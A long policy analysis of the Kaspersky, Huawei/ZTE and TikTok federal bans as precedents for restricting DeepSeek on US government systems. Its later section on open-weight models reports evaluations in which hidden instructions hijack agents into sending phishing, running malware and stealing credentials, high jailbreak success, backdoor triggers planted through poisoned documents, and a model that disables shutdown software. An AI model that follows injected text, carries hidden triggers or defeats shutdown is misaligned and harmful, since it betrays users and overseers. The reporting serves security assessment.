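# The Huawei, ZTE and TikTok bans as precedents for keeping DeepSeek out of US government systems

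## The earlier federal bans: Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE, and TikTok

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China, owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that nearly matched the best American systems in mathematics and coding, and DeepSeek said the model had cost far less to build. The company's free app topped the American download charts within days. Officials in Washington worried that China had nearly caught up in a field the United States expected to lead. They also worried that Americans, some on government computers, were typing questions and documents into a service subject to Chinese law.

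DeepSeek's app and website run the model on the company's servers, so DeepSeek receives every prompt, including any text the user pastes in. DeepSeek also releases open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's answers) and run them on their own machine. An agency that did this on a closed network would send DeepSeek nothing, but it would still depend on a model trained in China, with any flaws that training left in it.

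Between 2017 and 2022, the US government barred Kaspersky antivirus software, telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and the TikTok app from its systems. In 2018 Congress also set up a general procedure for acting against suppliers not named in any statute. From 2025, members of Congress used these measures as models for restricting DeepSeek. The measures apply to what federal agencies and their contractors buy and use, not to private users. They vary in severity, because exclusion stops new purchases while removal takes out products an agency has already installed.

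### Kaspersky

Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow cybersecurity company, sold antivirus software that ran on computers across the federal government. Buyers of antivirus software need to trust its maker because the software opens nearly every file on a machine, runs with high system privileges and exchanges data with the maker's servers to recognize new threats. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) judged that the Russian government could exploit that access with or without the company's cooperation, and cited Russian laws that let the intelligence services compel firms to help. Kaspersky denied helping any government spy.

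DHS issued a binding operational directive, a cybersecurity order that civilian agencies must follow. Agencies had 30 days to identify Kaspersky products on their systems and 60 days to plan their removal. At 90 days, unless DHS told them otherwise, they had to start carrying out the plan.

The directive was easy to withdraw and could not cover military or intelligence systems. Congress fixed both weaknesses that December in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2018. The NDAA, the annual defense policy law, often includes provisions that apply well beyond the Defense Department. Section 1634 banned the entire federal government from using Kaspersky products from October 2018. The administration then extended the ban to federal contracts through an interim rule, according to PubKGroup's *New Federal Contracting Rule Cuts Off Kaspersky*.

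The Kaspersky ban covers anything the company developed or provided, even in part, and any product with components that use Kaspersky hardware or software, according to the contract language in *FAR Class Deviation (Number 25-23) for FAR Part 40*, which DHS's chief procurement officer, Paul Courtney, approved for the department's purchases. It therefore bars an American security product that contains a Kaspersky scanning engine, however small the engine's role. For contractors, the ban covers only what they supply to the government and what they use in performing the contract, so a firm may keep Kaspersky on machines that do no federal work.

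### Section 889: Huawei, ZTE and three camera and radio makers

Huawei is the world's largest maker of telecommunications network equipment, and ZTE is a smaller, partly state-owned Chinese competitor. Congress acted against Huawei mostly because of the harm it might do. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the company could use its place in American networks to spy undetected. From 2017 officials also cited China's new National Intelligence Law, which obliges organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. Huawei denies that it builds back doors for the Chinese government, and *Huawei and U.S. Law* (Mulligan and Linebaugh, 2021) notes that outside analysts had not agreed on how secure its products were.

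Jill Gallagher's 2022 study for the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service (CRS), *U.S. Restrictions on Huawei Technologies*, traces the restrictions to Section 1656 of the FY2018 NDAA. That narrow provision kept Huawei equipment out of the Defense Department's most sensitive systems, such as nuclear command and ballistic missile defense. Eight months later, in August 2018, Congress passed a much broader restriction, Section 889 of the FY2019 NDAA.

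Section 889 names five companies and extends to their subsidiaries and affiliates. It covers Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment whatever its purpose. For Hytera, which makes radios, and Hikvision and Dahua, which make surveillance cameras, it covers telecommunications and video surveillance equipment only when used for public safety, the security of government facilities, the surveillance of critical infrastructure or other national security purposes. It also covers services that the five companies provide or that run on their equipment. The Secretary of Defense, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence or the director of the FBI, may add equipment or services from any company that the Secretary reasonably believes the Chinese government owns, controls or is otherwise connected to.

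Part A of the section, in force since August 13, 2019, bars agencies from buying covered equipment or any system that relies on it. Part B, in force since August 13, 2020, bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses such equipment, even if that use is unrelated to federal work.

Suppose an accounting firm works for a federal agency and has a Huawei router in a branch office that serves only private clients. Part A does not prohibit this, because the firm is not supplying the router to the government. Part A would apply if the firm installed the router in the agency's offices as part of the job. Part B applies already, because the firm uses covered equipment, even if only for private clients. The agency may not contract with the firm unless the firm replaces the router or obtains a waiver.

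Both parts apply only where the equipment is a "substantial or essential component" of a system, or critical technology within it. The procurement rules define such a component as one necessary for the proper function or performance of the equipment, system or service. A router that an office network depends on easily meets this definition. By submitting an offer, a company represents that it has made a reasonable inquiry into the information in its possession, but the rules do not require an audit. Under a rule that the government's procurement regulators proposed in June 2026, the Part B duty would stay with the prime contractor and would not pass down to subcontractors.

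Congress imposed a third restriction, which since August 2020 has barred agencies from letting recipients use federal grants and loans to buy covered equipment.

There are two exceptions. One lets companies buy and provide services that connect to another party's facilities, such as roaming or backhaul (the link between a cell tower and the core network). Without it, an American carrier could hardly exchange traffic with a foreign network that contains Huawei equipment. The other exempts equipment that can neither route or redirect user data nor give any view into the data it handles. A plain connector might qualify, but a router would not because it directs traffic.

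Congress also provided two kinds of waiver. An agency head could grant a company a single waiver of up to two years if the company gave a compelling justification, described the covered equipment in its supply chain and presented a plan to phase it out. Congress counted the two years from the effective dates, so this option ended in August 2022. The Director of National Intelligence may still grant a waiver if it is in US national security interests. The Justice Department holds such waivers for phones its agents use in countries where only covered devices work on the local network, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Selected Agencies Have Taken Steps to Address Risks of Equipment* (2026).

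Although Section 889 extends to equipment in contractors' offices, it is less strict than the Kaspersky ban about equipment that agencies already own. Agencies may not buy the banned equipment, but GAO notes that they may keep using what they bought before the prohibition took effect. A federal court rejected Huawei's challenge to the section in 2020.

### TikTok

The TikTok measure is a device ban, which prohibits having or using an app on government equipment. The concern was that the Chinese government could obtain data from federal employees' phones through ByteDance, the private company headquartered in Beijing that owned TikTok. Congress included the No TikTok on Government Devices Act in a large spending law, which the President signed on December 29, 2022. The act gave the White House budget office 60 days to write standards for removing the app, according to *Hawley Demands OMB Expedite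 Implementation of TikTok Ban on Government Devices* (2023), a statement from the office of Senator Josh Hawley, the bill's original sponsor.

The act defines a "covered application" as TikTok or any successor app or service that ByteDance, or an entity it owns, develops or provides. ByteDance therefore could not have got TikTok back onto federal phones by renaming it. The definition does not obviously extend to ByteDance's other products, and it has no provision for adding apps from other companies.

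Budget director Shalanda Young (2023) issued the standards on February 27 in *"No TikTok on Government Devices" Implementation Guidance*. Within 30 days, agencies had to find and remove the app, prevent new installations and block internet traffic from their equipment to TikTok. Blocking the traffic matters because an employee could otherwise reach TikTok through a browser. Within 90 days, agencies had to stop using contracts whose requirements might involve the app, or amend them. From 120 days on, they had to write the ban into new solicitations and contract extensions if the contractor might use information technology in the work.

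Congress allowed exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Young required an agency head or a delegate to approve each exception for a specific program, for no more than a year at a time, and to record the steps that would keep the app away from sensitive data. No agency could exempt itself as a whole. Young also told agencies to tell the Federal Acquisition Security Council about other apps that posed a substantial supply chain risk. The council is central to the 2018 procedure described below.

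The contract rule followed on June 2, 2023, when DoD, GSA and NASA, which jointly write federal procurement regulations, issued the interim rule *Prohibition on a ByteDance Covered Application* (2023). It extended the ban to devices owned by contractors and their employees, including personal phones in bring-your-own-device programs, as a legal bulletin on JD Supra stressed. The clause covers only technology that a contractor uses or provides under the contract, so it excludes an employee's phone that isn't used for that work, whereas Part B of Section 889 has no such limit.

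The device ban no longer keeps the American version of TikTok off federal phones. A separate 2024 law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to app stores and hosting, and in January 2026 a joint venture with majority-American ownership took over the app. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), dated July 16, that the 2022 act no longer applied. The office read "owned" to mean a controlling stake, and reasoned that ByteDance no longer "developed" the app because the joint venture was retraining the app's recommendation algorithm on American data. On August 10, budget director Russell Vought withdrew Young's guidance in *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) and told agencies that employees may use TikTok on government devices.

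That reading is open to dispute. Congress included an exception for a qualifying sale in the 2024 law but not in the 2022 act, which could suggest that it wanted a stricter rule for government phones. The Office of Legal Counsel conceded that this comparison alone could support either reading. ByteDance also still owns the algorithm's intellectual property and licenses a copy to the joint venture, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026), and some members of Congress have questioned how much influence that leaves it. The 2022 act remains law, and the contractor clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on a ByteDance Covered Application* (2023) kept its original wording in the edition effective from March 2026. Still, the executive branch ended the ban in practice without a vote in Congress. It could do so because Congress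 had defined the target by its owner, and a DeepSeek ban written the same way would have the same weakness.

### The 2018 supply chain act

Each of these bans required officials or legislators to single out a company first. Partly in response to the Kaspersky case, Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) in December 2018 to create a standing procedure for handling supply chain risks. Until then, individual agencies or small groups of them had dealt with these risks ad hoc, as the Federal Acquisition Security Council (2021) acknowledged in the rule that governs its work. An official from the White House budget office chairs the council (FASC), whose members include Homeland Security, Defense, Justice, Commerce and the intelligence agencies.

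A review can start with a referral from a council member, a written request from an agency head or credible information from anyone inside or outside government. The council then weighs a list of factors. Several would apply directly to an AI service: the product's access to data and system privileges, the laws of the country where the supplier operates, any transmission of data abroad, and the supplier's or the government's ability to reduce the risk. The list is not exhaustive and no factor has a fixed weight, but foreign ownership alone cannot justify an order against a supplier that otherwise qualifies for federal contracts.

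If the Federal Acquisition Security Council decides to recommend an order, it must summarize any significant contrary information and explain why less intrusive measures would not be enough. It also notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to submit information and arguments against the recommendation. The notice sets out the criteria the council relied on and, as far as security permits, the underlying information. The council may withdraw its recommendation if the supplier has reduced the risk enough. One public comment on an earlier version of the rule asked that suppliers be notified at the start of a review. The council refused, saying it might sometimes be unwise to tell a company it was under review.

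The council can only recommend a ban to three officials, who each decide for their own part of the government. The Secretary of Homeland Security may issue orders for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the Defense Department and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies and the systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence. An order can exclude a supplier or product from future purchases, remove a product from agency systems, or both. An agency that needs an exception must ask the issuing official in writing, with a compelling justification and a description of how it will limit the risk. Contractors must check a federal database for orders, but an order issued after a solicitation binds them only if the agency amends the solicitation or contract to include it.

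In principle, this is the most flexible of the four instruments and the easiest to apply to AI. It covers information technology, including software and "cloud computing services of all types," so it covers a hosted model without a new definition. It is also the slowest to start, because the council must build a case and consider the supplier's response. The first public order came only in September 2025, according to Inside Government Contracts.

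### Where the rules now sit

Procurement officials have been gathering the contract rules for all four measures into Part 40 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for government purchasing, but the move is incomplete. In the edition effective from March 2026, *Part 40* (2026) contains only a ban on certain foreign drones and refers readers elsewhere for the rest. The combined version operates through temporary departures from the regulation that individual agencies have adopted, such as the one Courtney approved for DHS from November 2025. In June 2026 the FAR Council proposed making the combined version permanent. The law firm Wiley cautioned in *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026) that contractors would have one place to look but would still have to analyze each ban separately.

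| Measure | Target | What it bans | Who must comply | Who can add a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky directive and Section 1634 (2017) | Kaspersky Lab, its successors and affiliates | Any use, including as a component; agencies had to remove existing copies | All federal agencies; contractors in their federal work | Congress |
| Section 889 (2018) | Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision, Dahua and affiliates | New purchases (Part A); contracts with firms that use the equipment (Part B); grant and loan spending on it | Agencies; contractors across their whole business; grant and loan recipients | Secretary of Defense, for companies tied to the Chinese government |
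| TikTok act (2022) | TikTok and successor apps from ByteDance | Presence or use on devices; since August 2026 not applied to the American version | Executive agencies; contractors in their federal work | Congress |
| FASCSA (2018) | Any supplier or product named in an order | Purchase, continued use, or both, as the order specifies | Agencies within the order's scope and their contractors | Homeland Security, Defense or the Director of National Intelligence, after a FASC recommendation |

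## The case for treating DeepSeek like Huawei and TikTok

Federal offices began blocking DeepSeek before Congress had a bill to consider. On January 24, 2025, the Navy told service members not to use DeepSeek's models "in any capacity." Four days later, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks blocked the service, after reports that Defense Department employees had used it on government devices for about two days. NASA and the House of Representatives' administrative office issued bans by the end of the month, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. Each order covered one organization, whose managers could withdraw it at any time. Some members of Congress wanted a rule for the whole executive branch, and they could model it on the Huawei, ZTE and TikTok bans.

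### The argument

Supporters rarely set out their reasoning in full, but their statements amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Chinese law can compel DeepSeek to give data to the Chinese government.
2. Government information reaches DeepSeek whenever an official types it into the company's app.
3. Officials may act on that risk without proof that DeepSeek has already abused its position.
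4. The government may choose its own suppliers.

They conclude that the government should keep DeepSeek off its systems, as it did with Huawei and TikTok.

The Office of Senator Bill Cassidy makes the strongest claim about Chinese law in *Cassidy, Rosen Introduce Legislation to Protect Sensitive Federal Data from DeepSeek* (2025), which states that DeepSeek "is required by Chinese law to share the data it collects" with the government and its intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service's report on TikTok more cautiously states that China's anti-espionage, cybersecurity and data security laws compel firms to support the state security authorities, and that the Communist Party requires firms to house a Party committee that may attend board meetings. A duty to help when asked does not mean that a company routinely hands over everything it collects, but the duty alone is enough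 for the supporters' argument. It binds every company in China, so anyone who accepts it as a reason to exclude DeepSeek also has a reason to exclude Alibaba's Qwen models.

The point about government information is arguably stronger for DeepSeek than for the earlier targets. TikTok mostly collects data about the person holding the phone, whereas an employee may paste a draft contract or a personnel file into a chatbot. Huawei equipment carries traffic that the sender may have encrypted, but DeepSeek's servers must process the readable text of a prompt to answer it. Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, said, "By feeding sensitive data into systems like DeepSeek, we give China another weapon."

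Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued for acting early. He told Confino (2025), in *Congressman sponsoring DeepSeek ban says China has 'tried many, many' times*, that China had repeatedly used software and devices to capture Americans' data, "and so we're right to be vigilant here." He presented a ban as a first step while Congress investigated, and he had asked for a classified briefing on what DeepSeek had collected and how it was connected to the Chinese government. The precedents support acting early, since Homeland Security acted against Kaspersky because of what Russia could do with the software. But Gottheimer also claimed in a public statement that there was "deeply disturbing evidence" that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' sensitive data. The argument for acting early does not depend on that claim, and the evidence that sponsors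 made public does not establish it.

The last premise has the firmest legal support. A federal court rejected Huawei's challenge to Section 889 in 2020, treating federal contracts as a privilege and not a right. A May 2025 Lawfare review of the measures against Kaspersky, Chinese telecommunications equipment and TikTok found support for them in both parties and all three branches of government. It also found a tension between banning a foreign product outright and allowing it under conditions. A ban is lawful because the government is free to refuse a supplier, but conditions could still work better.

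Limiting the ban to government systems also makes it less disruptive, because private users can keep using DeepSeek. Senator Josh Hawley's January 2025 bill would have gone much further, barring imports and exports of AI technology between the United States and China.

### The device bill and the TikTok act

Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) in the House on February 7 with 16 cosponsors. Senators Jacky Rosen, Jon Husted and Pete Ricketts introduced a nearly identical Senate bill, also titled *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), on February 27. The drafters copied the TikTok law almost word for word, and Brown (2025), in *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*, likened the proposal to the existing TikTok policy.

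The DeepSeek bill copies the definition of the banned app from the *No TikTok on Government Devices Act*, including successor apps, but replaces TikTok with "the DeepSeek application" and ByteDance with "High Flyer". It keeps the TikTok law's 60-day deadline for setting standards for removing the app and its exceptions for law enforcement, national security work and security research. It also has the White House budget office consult the same officials: the heads of the General Services Administration and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense.

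The TikTok law and the DeepSeek bill both take their definition of "information technology" from an existing statute. As FEDweek noted of the TikTok law, that definition includes equipment a contractor uses under a contract that requires its use. The DeepSeek bill does not mention contractors, but procurement officials could have relied on the definition to extend the ban to them, as they did with TikTok. Inside Global Tech warned that such a rule might not exempt off-the-shelf products or very small purchases.

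The copied language also has two weaknesses. The bill names DeepSeek's "application," which suits a product like TikTok that people can use only through its owner's service. The ban might not cover an agency that downloaded DeepSeek's open weights and ran them in its own software. The bill also identifies its target by its link to High-Flyer, not to China. Under the reading the Justice Department applied to TikTok in 2026, the ban might no longer cover DeepSeek if High-Flyer transferred it to another owner, even a Chinese one.

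In January 2026 Representative Jefferson Shreve proposed a bill to avoid naming one company at a time. It would have the budget office keep a list of risky Chinese apps and give agencies 60 days to remove each app once it is identified, according to Congress.wiki's *Securing Federal Devices from Chinese Applications Act*.

### The contractor bill and Part B

On May 7, 2025, Cassidy and Rosen introduced the *Protection Against Foreign Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025*. It would bar companies with active federal contracts from using the DeepSeek application, or a successor from High-Flyer, to carry out or support work on those contracts.

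SC Media's *Senate bill seeks to block federal use of DeepSeek* described the proposal as an echo of the restrictions on Huawei and TikTok. Like Part B of Section 889, the bill covers what contractors use themselves and not only what they sell to the government. But its scope is closer to that of the TikTok contract clause, because Part B covers a contractor's whole business and the bill covers only its federal work. Under the bill, an accounting firm could use DeepSeek to prepare a private client's tax return but not to audit a federal agency. Under a true copy of Part B, the firm would lose its federal contracts in both cases.

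Part B also binds the agencies, whereas the prohibition in Cassidy and Rosen's bill applies to the contractor. Their bill has no penalty, no duty to certify compliance and no instruction to add the ban to procurement regulations, so it leaves open how an agency would learn of a violation or respond to one. The Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Defense Secretary, could grant waivers case by case for research or for a particular contract's national security objective.

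The second half of the bill would require the Commerce Secretary to report within a year on AI platforms from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including where they store Americans' data, whether those governments can obtain it, and how censorship laws and propaganda affect the platforms. A skeptic would want these questions answered before a ban, but Cassidy and Rosen put the ban first, in keeping with the precautionary argument.

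### The No Adversarial AI Act and the supply chain council

The third proposal, the *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), names no company. Representatives John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, introduced the House version on June 25, 2025 with LaHood and Ritchie Torres. Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters introduced the Senate version the same day. The bill is modeled on the 2018 supply chain act and relies on the same Federal Acquisition Security Council.

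After enactment, the council would have 60 days to list any AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary," agency heads would have 90 days to review the listed products and consider excluding or removing them, and the budget office would have 180 days to publish the list. The council would have to update the list at least every 180 days. If the council took its full 60 days, agencies would have only 30 days for their review. Suppliers might not see the list until three months after the agencies' deadline.

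An agency head could approve an exception by notifying the budget office and two congressional committees in writing. The House draft of the *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) allows exceptions for four purposes:

- scientifically valid research;
- evaluation, training, testing or analysis;
- counterterrorism or counterintelligence;
- avoiding harm to mission-critical functions.

Under the bill, to get a product off the list, its owner would have to certify, with supporting information, that no foreign adversary produced or developed it, and the council would have to agree. This is stricter than the 2018 procedure, which lets a supplier argue that it has reduced the risk. DeepSeek would stay on the list even if it moved all its servers to Virginia, because the test is a product's origin.

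The bill is also weaker than its title suggests. The House draft has a section headed "Prohibition on acquiring and use of foreign adversary AI," but it requires agencies only to "review and consider" exclusion and removal. They would do so under an existing power, also from the 2018 act, that lets an agency head shut a risky supplier out of the agency's own purchases. An agency could review DeepSeek, decide to keep it and still comply. Moolenaar nevertheless described the bill in October 2026, in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), as "banning all foreign adversary AI models from federal IT systems."

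The bill's definitions also leave doubt about whether its list would cover DeepSeek. A "foreign adversary" is China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A "foreign adversary entity" also includes companies based in those countries, companies in which their citizens or firms hold at least 20 percent, and anyone under their direction or control. The instruction to write the list uses only the narrower term. Read literally, it covers AI that the Chinese state developed, and DeepSeek could argue that it is exempt as a private company. The sponsors clearly meant to include it, and a court or the council might well read the bill that way, but a one-word change would have removed the doubt. The 20 percent threshold is also easy to avoid. ByteDance's remaining 19.9 percent stake in the American TikTok venture would, by itself, fall just below it.

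In August 2025 Krishnamoorthi tried to add the proposal to the annual defense bill. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025) would have required agencies to repeat their reviews every 180 days, but it kept the "review and consider" wording and the narrow term in the list instruction. The defense act that Congress passed that December restricted DeepSeek through other provisions.

### Where the bills stand

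The House device bill was still in committee in July 2026, with no hearings or amendments, according to the page *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* on the bill tracker PolicySoup. PolicySoup also listed the Senate version of that bill and the House version of the *No Adversarial AI Act* as in committee in June. In October, Moolenaar was still using the phrase "if passed" about the latter act. AIP's page on the contractor bill, *Protection Against Foreign Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025*, listed no action after its introduction as of January 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

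### The evidence sponsors cited

The best evidence is DeepSeek's own privacy policy. According to the policy, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the company stores user data in China, where most of its servers are. This puts prompts within reach of Chinese law and supports the first two premises without any disputed technical analysis. Homeland Security later relied on the same concern, citing servers in China and the potential for Beijing to obtain sensitive data, as Chan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*. The policy is not evidence that Chinese officials have asked for any American's data, and it is not relevant to a downloaded model running on an agency's own computers.

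The second piece of evidence came from Feroot Security, a Canadian cybersecurity firm. *A new bill would ban DeepSeek from government devices* (Confino, 2025) reports that Feroot found code on DeepSeek's website, apparently hidden on purpose, that could send user data to CMPassport.com. China Mobile, a state-owned carrier that American regulators have barred from the US market since 2019, controls that site. Brown reported more narrowly that the code "could send some user login information" to the carrier. LaHood stated as fact that DeepSeek "acquires the data of U.S. users" and stores it for use by the Communist Party. But these reports do not describe anyone observing a transfer, and the code might have an ordinary purpose, such as letting China Mobile's customers sign in. Even so, a security officer could reasonably object to a hidden connection to a barred carrier.

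In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP gathered these and other charges in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report that called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security. According to its executive summary, the app sends data to China and creates security vulnerabilities for its users, and the model covertly censors information as Chinese law requires. The committee also wrote that DeepSeek appeared to have built its model with stolen American technology and American chips.

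These charges differ in how much they help the case for a procurement ban. The charge about data is directly relevant, but it partly repeats the earlier evidence. HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion* says the data passes through infrastructure connected to a "Chinese military company," which appears to mean China Mobile. Censorship matters to an agency that wants accurate answers about China, even when the agency runs the model itself. According to Claims Journal (2025), the committee used corporate filings to show state ties, saying they linked DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and High-Flyer to state-connected hardware distributors and a Chinese research institute. Such filings can reveal relationships, but they cannot show that officials direct what DeepSeek does with its data.

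The chip allegations mainly support better export controls, not a ban on government use. The committee asked the chipmaker Nvidia for its sales records and, as FDD (2025) notes, urged Congress to improve export controls as well as address the risks from Chinese models. Whether DeepSeek obtained restricted chips has little bearing on whether a federal employee can safely use its app.

Distillation raises the same problem of relevance. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains a weaker model on them. The technique is common, and DeepSeek used it openly to make smaller versions of R1. Critics say DeepSeek also trained on the outputs of American models without permission. The Select Committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. OpenAI made a similar accusation, although the Congressional Research Service noted that other experts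 thought it would be difficult to prove.

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory on distillation. The next month, a bipartisan group in Congress proposed that NIST, the federal standards agency, develop guidance against it. One sponsor argued that distillation rewards stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). If the accusations are true, an agency has a reason to distrust DeepSeek as a business partner. But distillation takes information out of American AI companies, whereas the bans on Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok were mainly meant to stop information leaving the government. The remedy for distillation is to protect American models from copying, and a ban on federal use of DeepSeek would do little to protect them.

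### What the Congressional Research Service wrote

Neither of the two relevant CRS publications compares DeepSeek with the earlier targets. The July 2025 paper on DeepSeek, by the analyst Laurie Harris, does not mention Section 889, Kaspersky or TikTok. Harris notes the device bills and the agency bans, and describes the bills as covering DeepSeek's "models," which is broader than their wording. She also adds context that weakens the case for singling out one company. For example, she notes that researchers found R1 easy to manipulate into harmful answers, but that hackers had reportedly misused Google's Gemini too.

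Harris suggests that the United States might work with allies on AI that supports its security priorities. She expects Congress to debate transparency, levels of public and private investment, and ways to support innovation, secure deployment and competitiveness. She does not set out options for procurement.

The comparison of DeepSeek to Huawei and TikTok comes from bill sponsors, journalists and lawyers. The Congressional Research Service's August 2026 report on TikTok never mentions DeepSeek, even in its table of Chinese-linked platforms in the American market. It covers the device bans only briefly, mentions Huawei only for its operating system, and does not discuss Section 889 or Kaspersky. The report says Congress could oversee the TikTok deal, examine the risks of other Chinese platforms and supervise the executive branch's response to them. A reader could apply these general options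 to DeepSeek, though the report does not.

### The states

Three states that already barred TikTok from government devices did the same to DeepSeek within two weeks of one another. Texas Governor Greg Abbott issued the first of these bans on January 31, 2025, in an order that also covered RedNote, a Chinese alternative to TikTok. New York Governor Kathy Hochul banned DeepSeek from state-managed devices and networks on February 10, citing both censorship and surveillance.

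Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin signed the most detailed of the three orders the next day. It bars state employees and contract staff from using DeepSeek on state devices, and outside contractors from using it on equipment the state owns or leases. According to Inside Global Tech, it also bars anyone from reaching DeepSeek through the state's wireless networks, so it covers visitors who connect their personal phones to those networks.

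## The case that the earlier bans fit AI models poorly

The earlier bans fit DeepSeek's own app, because an agency can delete it and block its traffic, as agencies did with TikTok. Critics object mainly to treating downloadable models the same way, and to banning companies one by one instead of testing products and limiting how agencies use them.

### Models that send nothing to China

A Huawei router and the TikTok app both stay connected to their makers, who can collect data and send software updates. *Beyond Bans* (Gertz and Sherman, 2025) opposes bans as a default response to Chinese technology but supports the one on Huawei, partly because a single update could add malicious code long after inspectors had approved the equipment.

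An open-weight model run on a closed American server has no connection to its developer, and it stays the same until its user replaces it. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) accepts this point, though it favors eventual restrictions on Chinese models.

The best reply is that weights can have faults of their own. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, published the main federal evidence. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI ran 19 benchmarks on three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

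In one set of tests, CAISI tried to hijack agents, which are models that act through tools such as email. It hid instructions in material the agents would read, to divert them from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those running on the American frontier models. In the simulated office used for the test, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.

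CAISI also tested jailbreaking, or wording a request to get past a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

CAISI ran downloaded copies of the weights rather than using DeepSeek's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. All of these faults therefore remain when the model is hosted locally. Local hosting does keep prompts from being stored in China, prevent DeepSeek from changing the model remotely, and avoid any hidden code on its website.

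Of the remaining faults, hijacking is the most serious for an agency, because an AI agent that reads outside email will process text written by strangers. Jailbreaking matters less when the only users are the agency's own staff, and anyone who has the model's weights can remove its refusals anyway. The political slant matters to an analyst writing about Taiwan but hardly affects a programmer fixing a payroll system.

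CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published results on capability and cost but none on hijacking or jailbreaks. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models. It also found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found DeepSeek's best model more expensive. A Chinese AI safety group reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions. That model could still disable software meant to shut it down and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

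In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against a downloaded copy of the Chinese model. GLM-5.2 also resisted attacks tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American models. Its developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to the company. A Chinese developer can therefore largely fix the fault that most concerns an agency, but a ban based on origin would still exclude the improved model.

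Supporters can answer that CAISI's tests look for known weaknesses, while a developer could plant one that nobody knows to look for. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a model with a hidden trigger can pass leading safety benchmarks. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, cited research in which just 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in a model. He also cited the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that a DeepSeek model writes more vulnerable code when told it is working for Tibetans or Uighurs. According to Just Security, severe vulnerabilities increase by up to 50% on politically sensitive topics.

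Neither finding proves sabotage. The best-known 250-document experiment made fairly small models produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase, which is much easier than making a model leak files selectively. The flawed code might be a side effect of training a model to follow the Party line. But an agency cannot rule out a hidden trigger by inspecting a model's billions of weights. That is a good reason to keep these models out of systems that handle secrets or write critical software, but a weaker reason to forbid an agency from using them to summarize public documents on an isolated machine.

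### One company among many

DeepSeek has not stayed ahead of its Chinese rivals. CAISI rated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. DeepSeek's V4 Pro took the lead in spring 2026, and in June GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model from any country. Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month later. A ban that named only DeepSeek would have left federal employees free to use its strongest Chinese competitors.

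The charges against DeepSeek also apply to other companies. In their September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting capabilities from American models.

The obvious remedy is to define the target by country, which is the aim of the No Adversarial AI Act. Outside procurement, the Commerce Department prohibited Kaspersky's products by name in June 2024, then in January 2025 issued a rule on internet-connected vehicles that covers any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The vehicle rule is harder to evade, but it also covers companies that few people had in mind. As Gertz and Sherman point out, it would in principle shut Volvo's American dealerships, because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns Volvo. They expected Volvo to seek special permission to keep selling.

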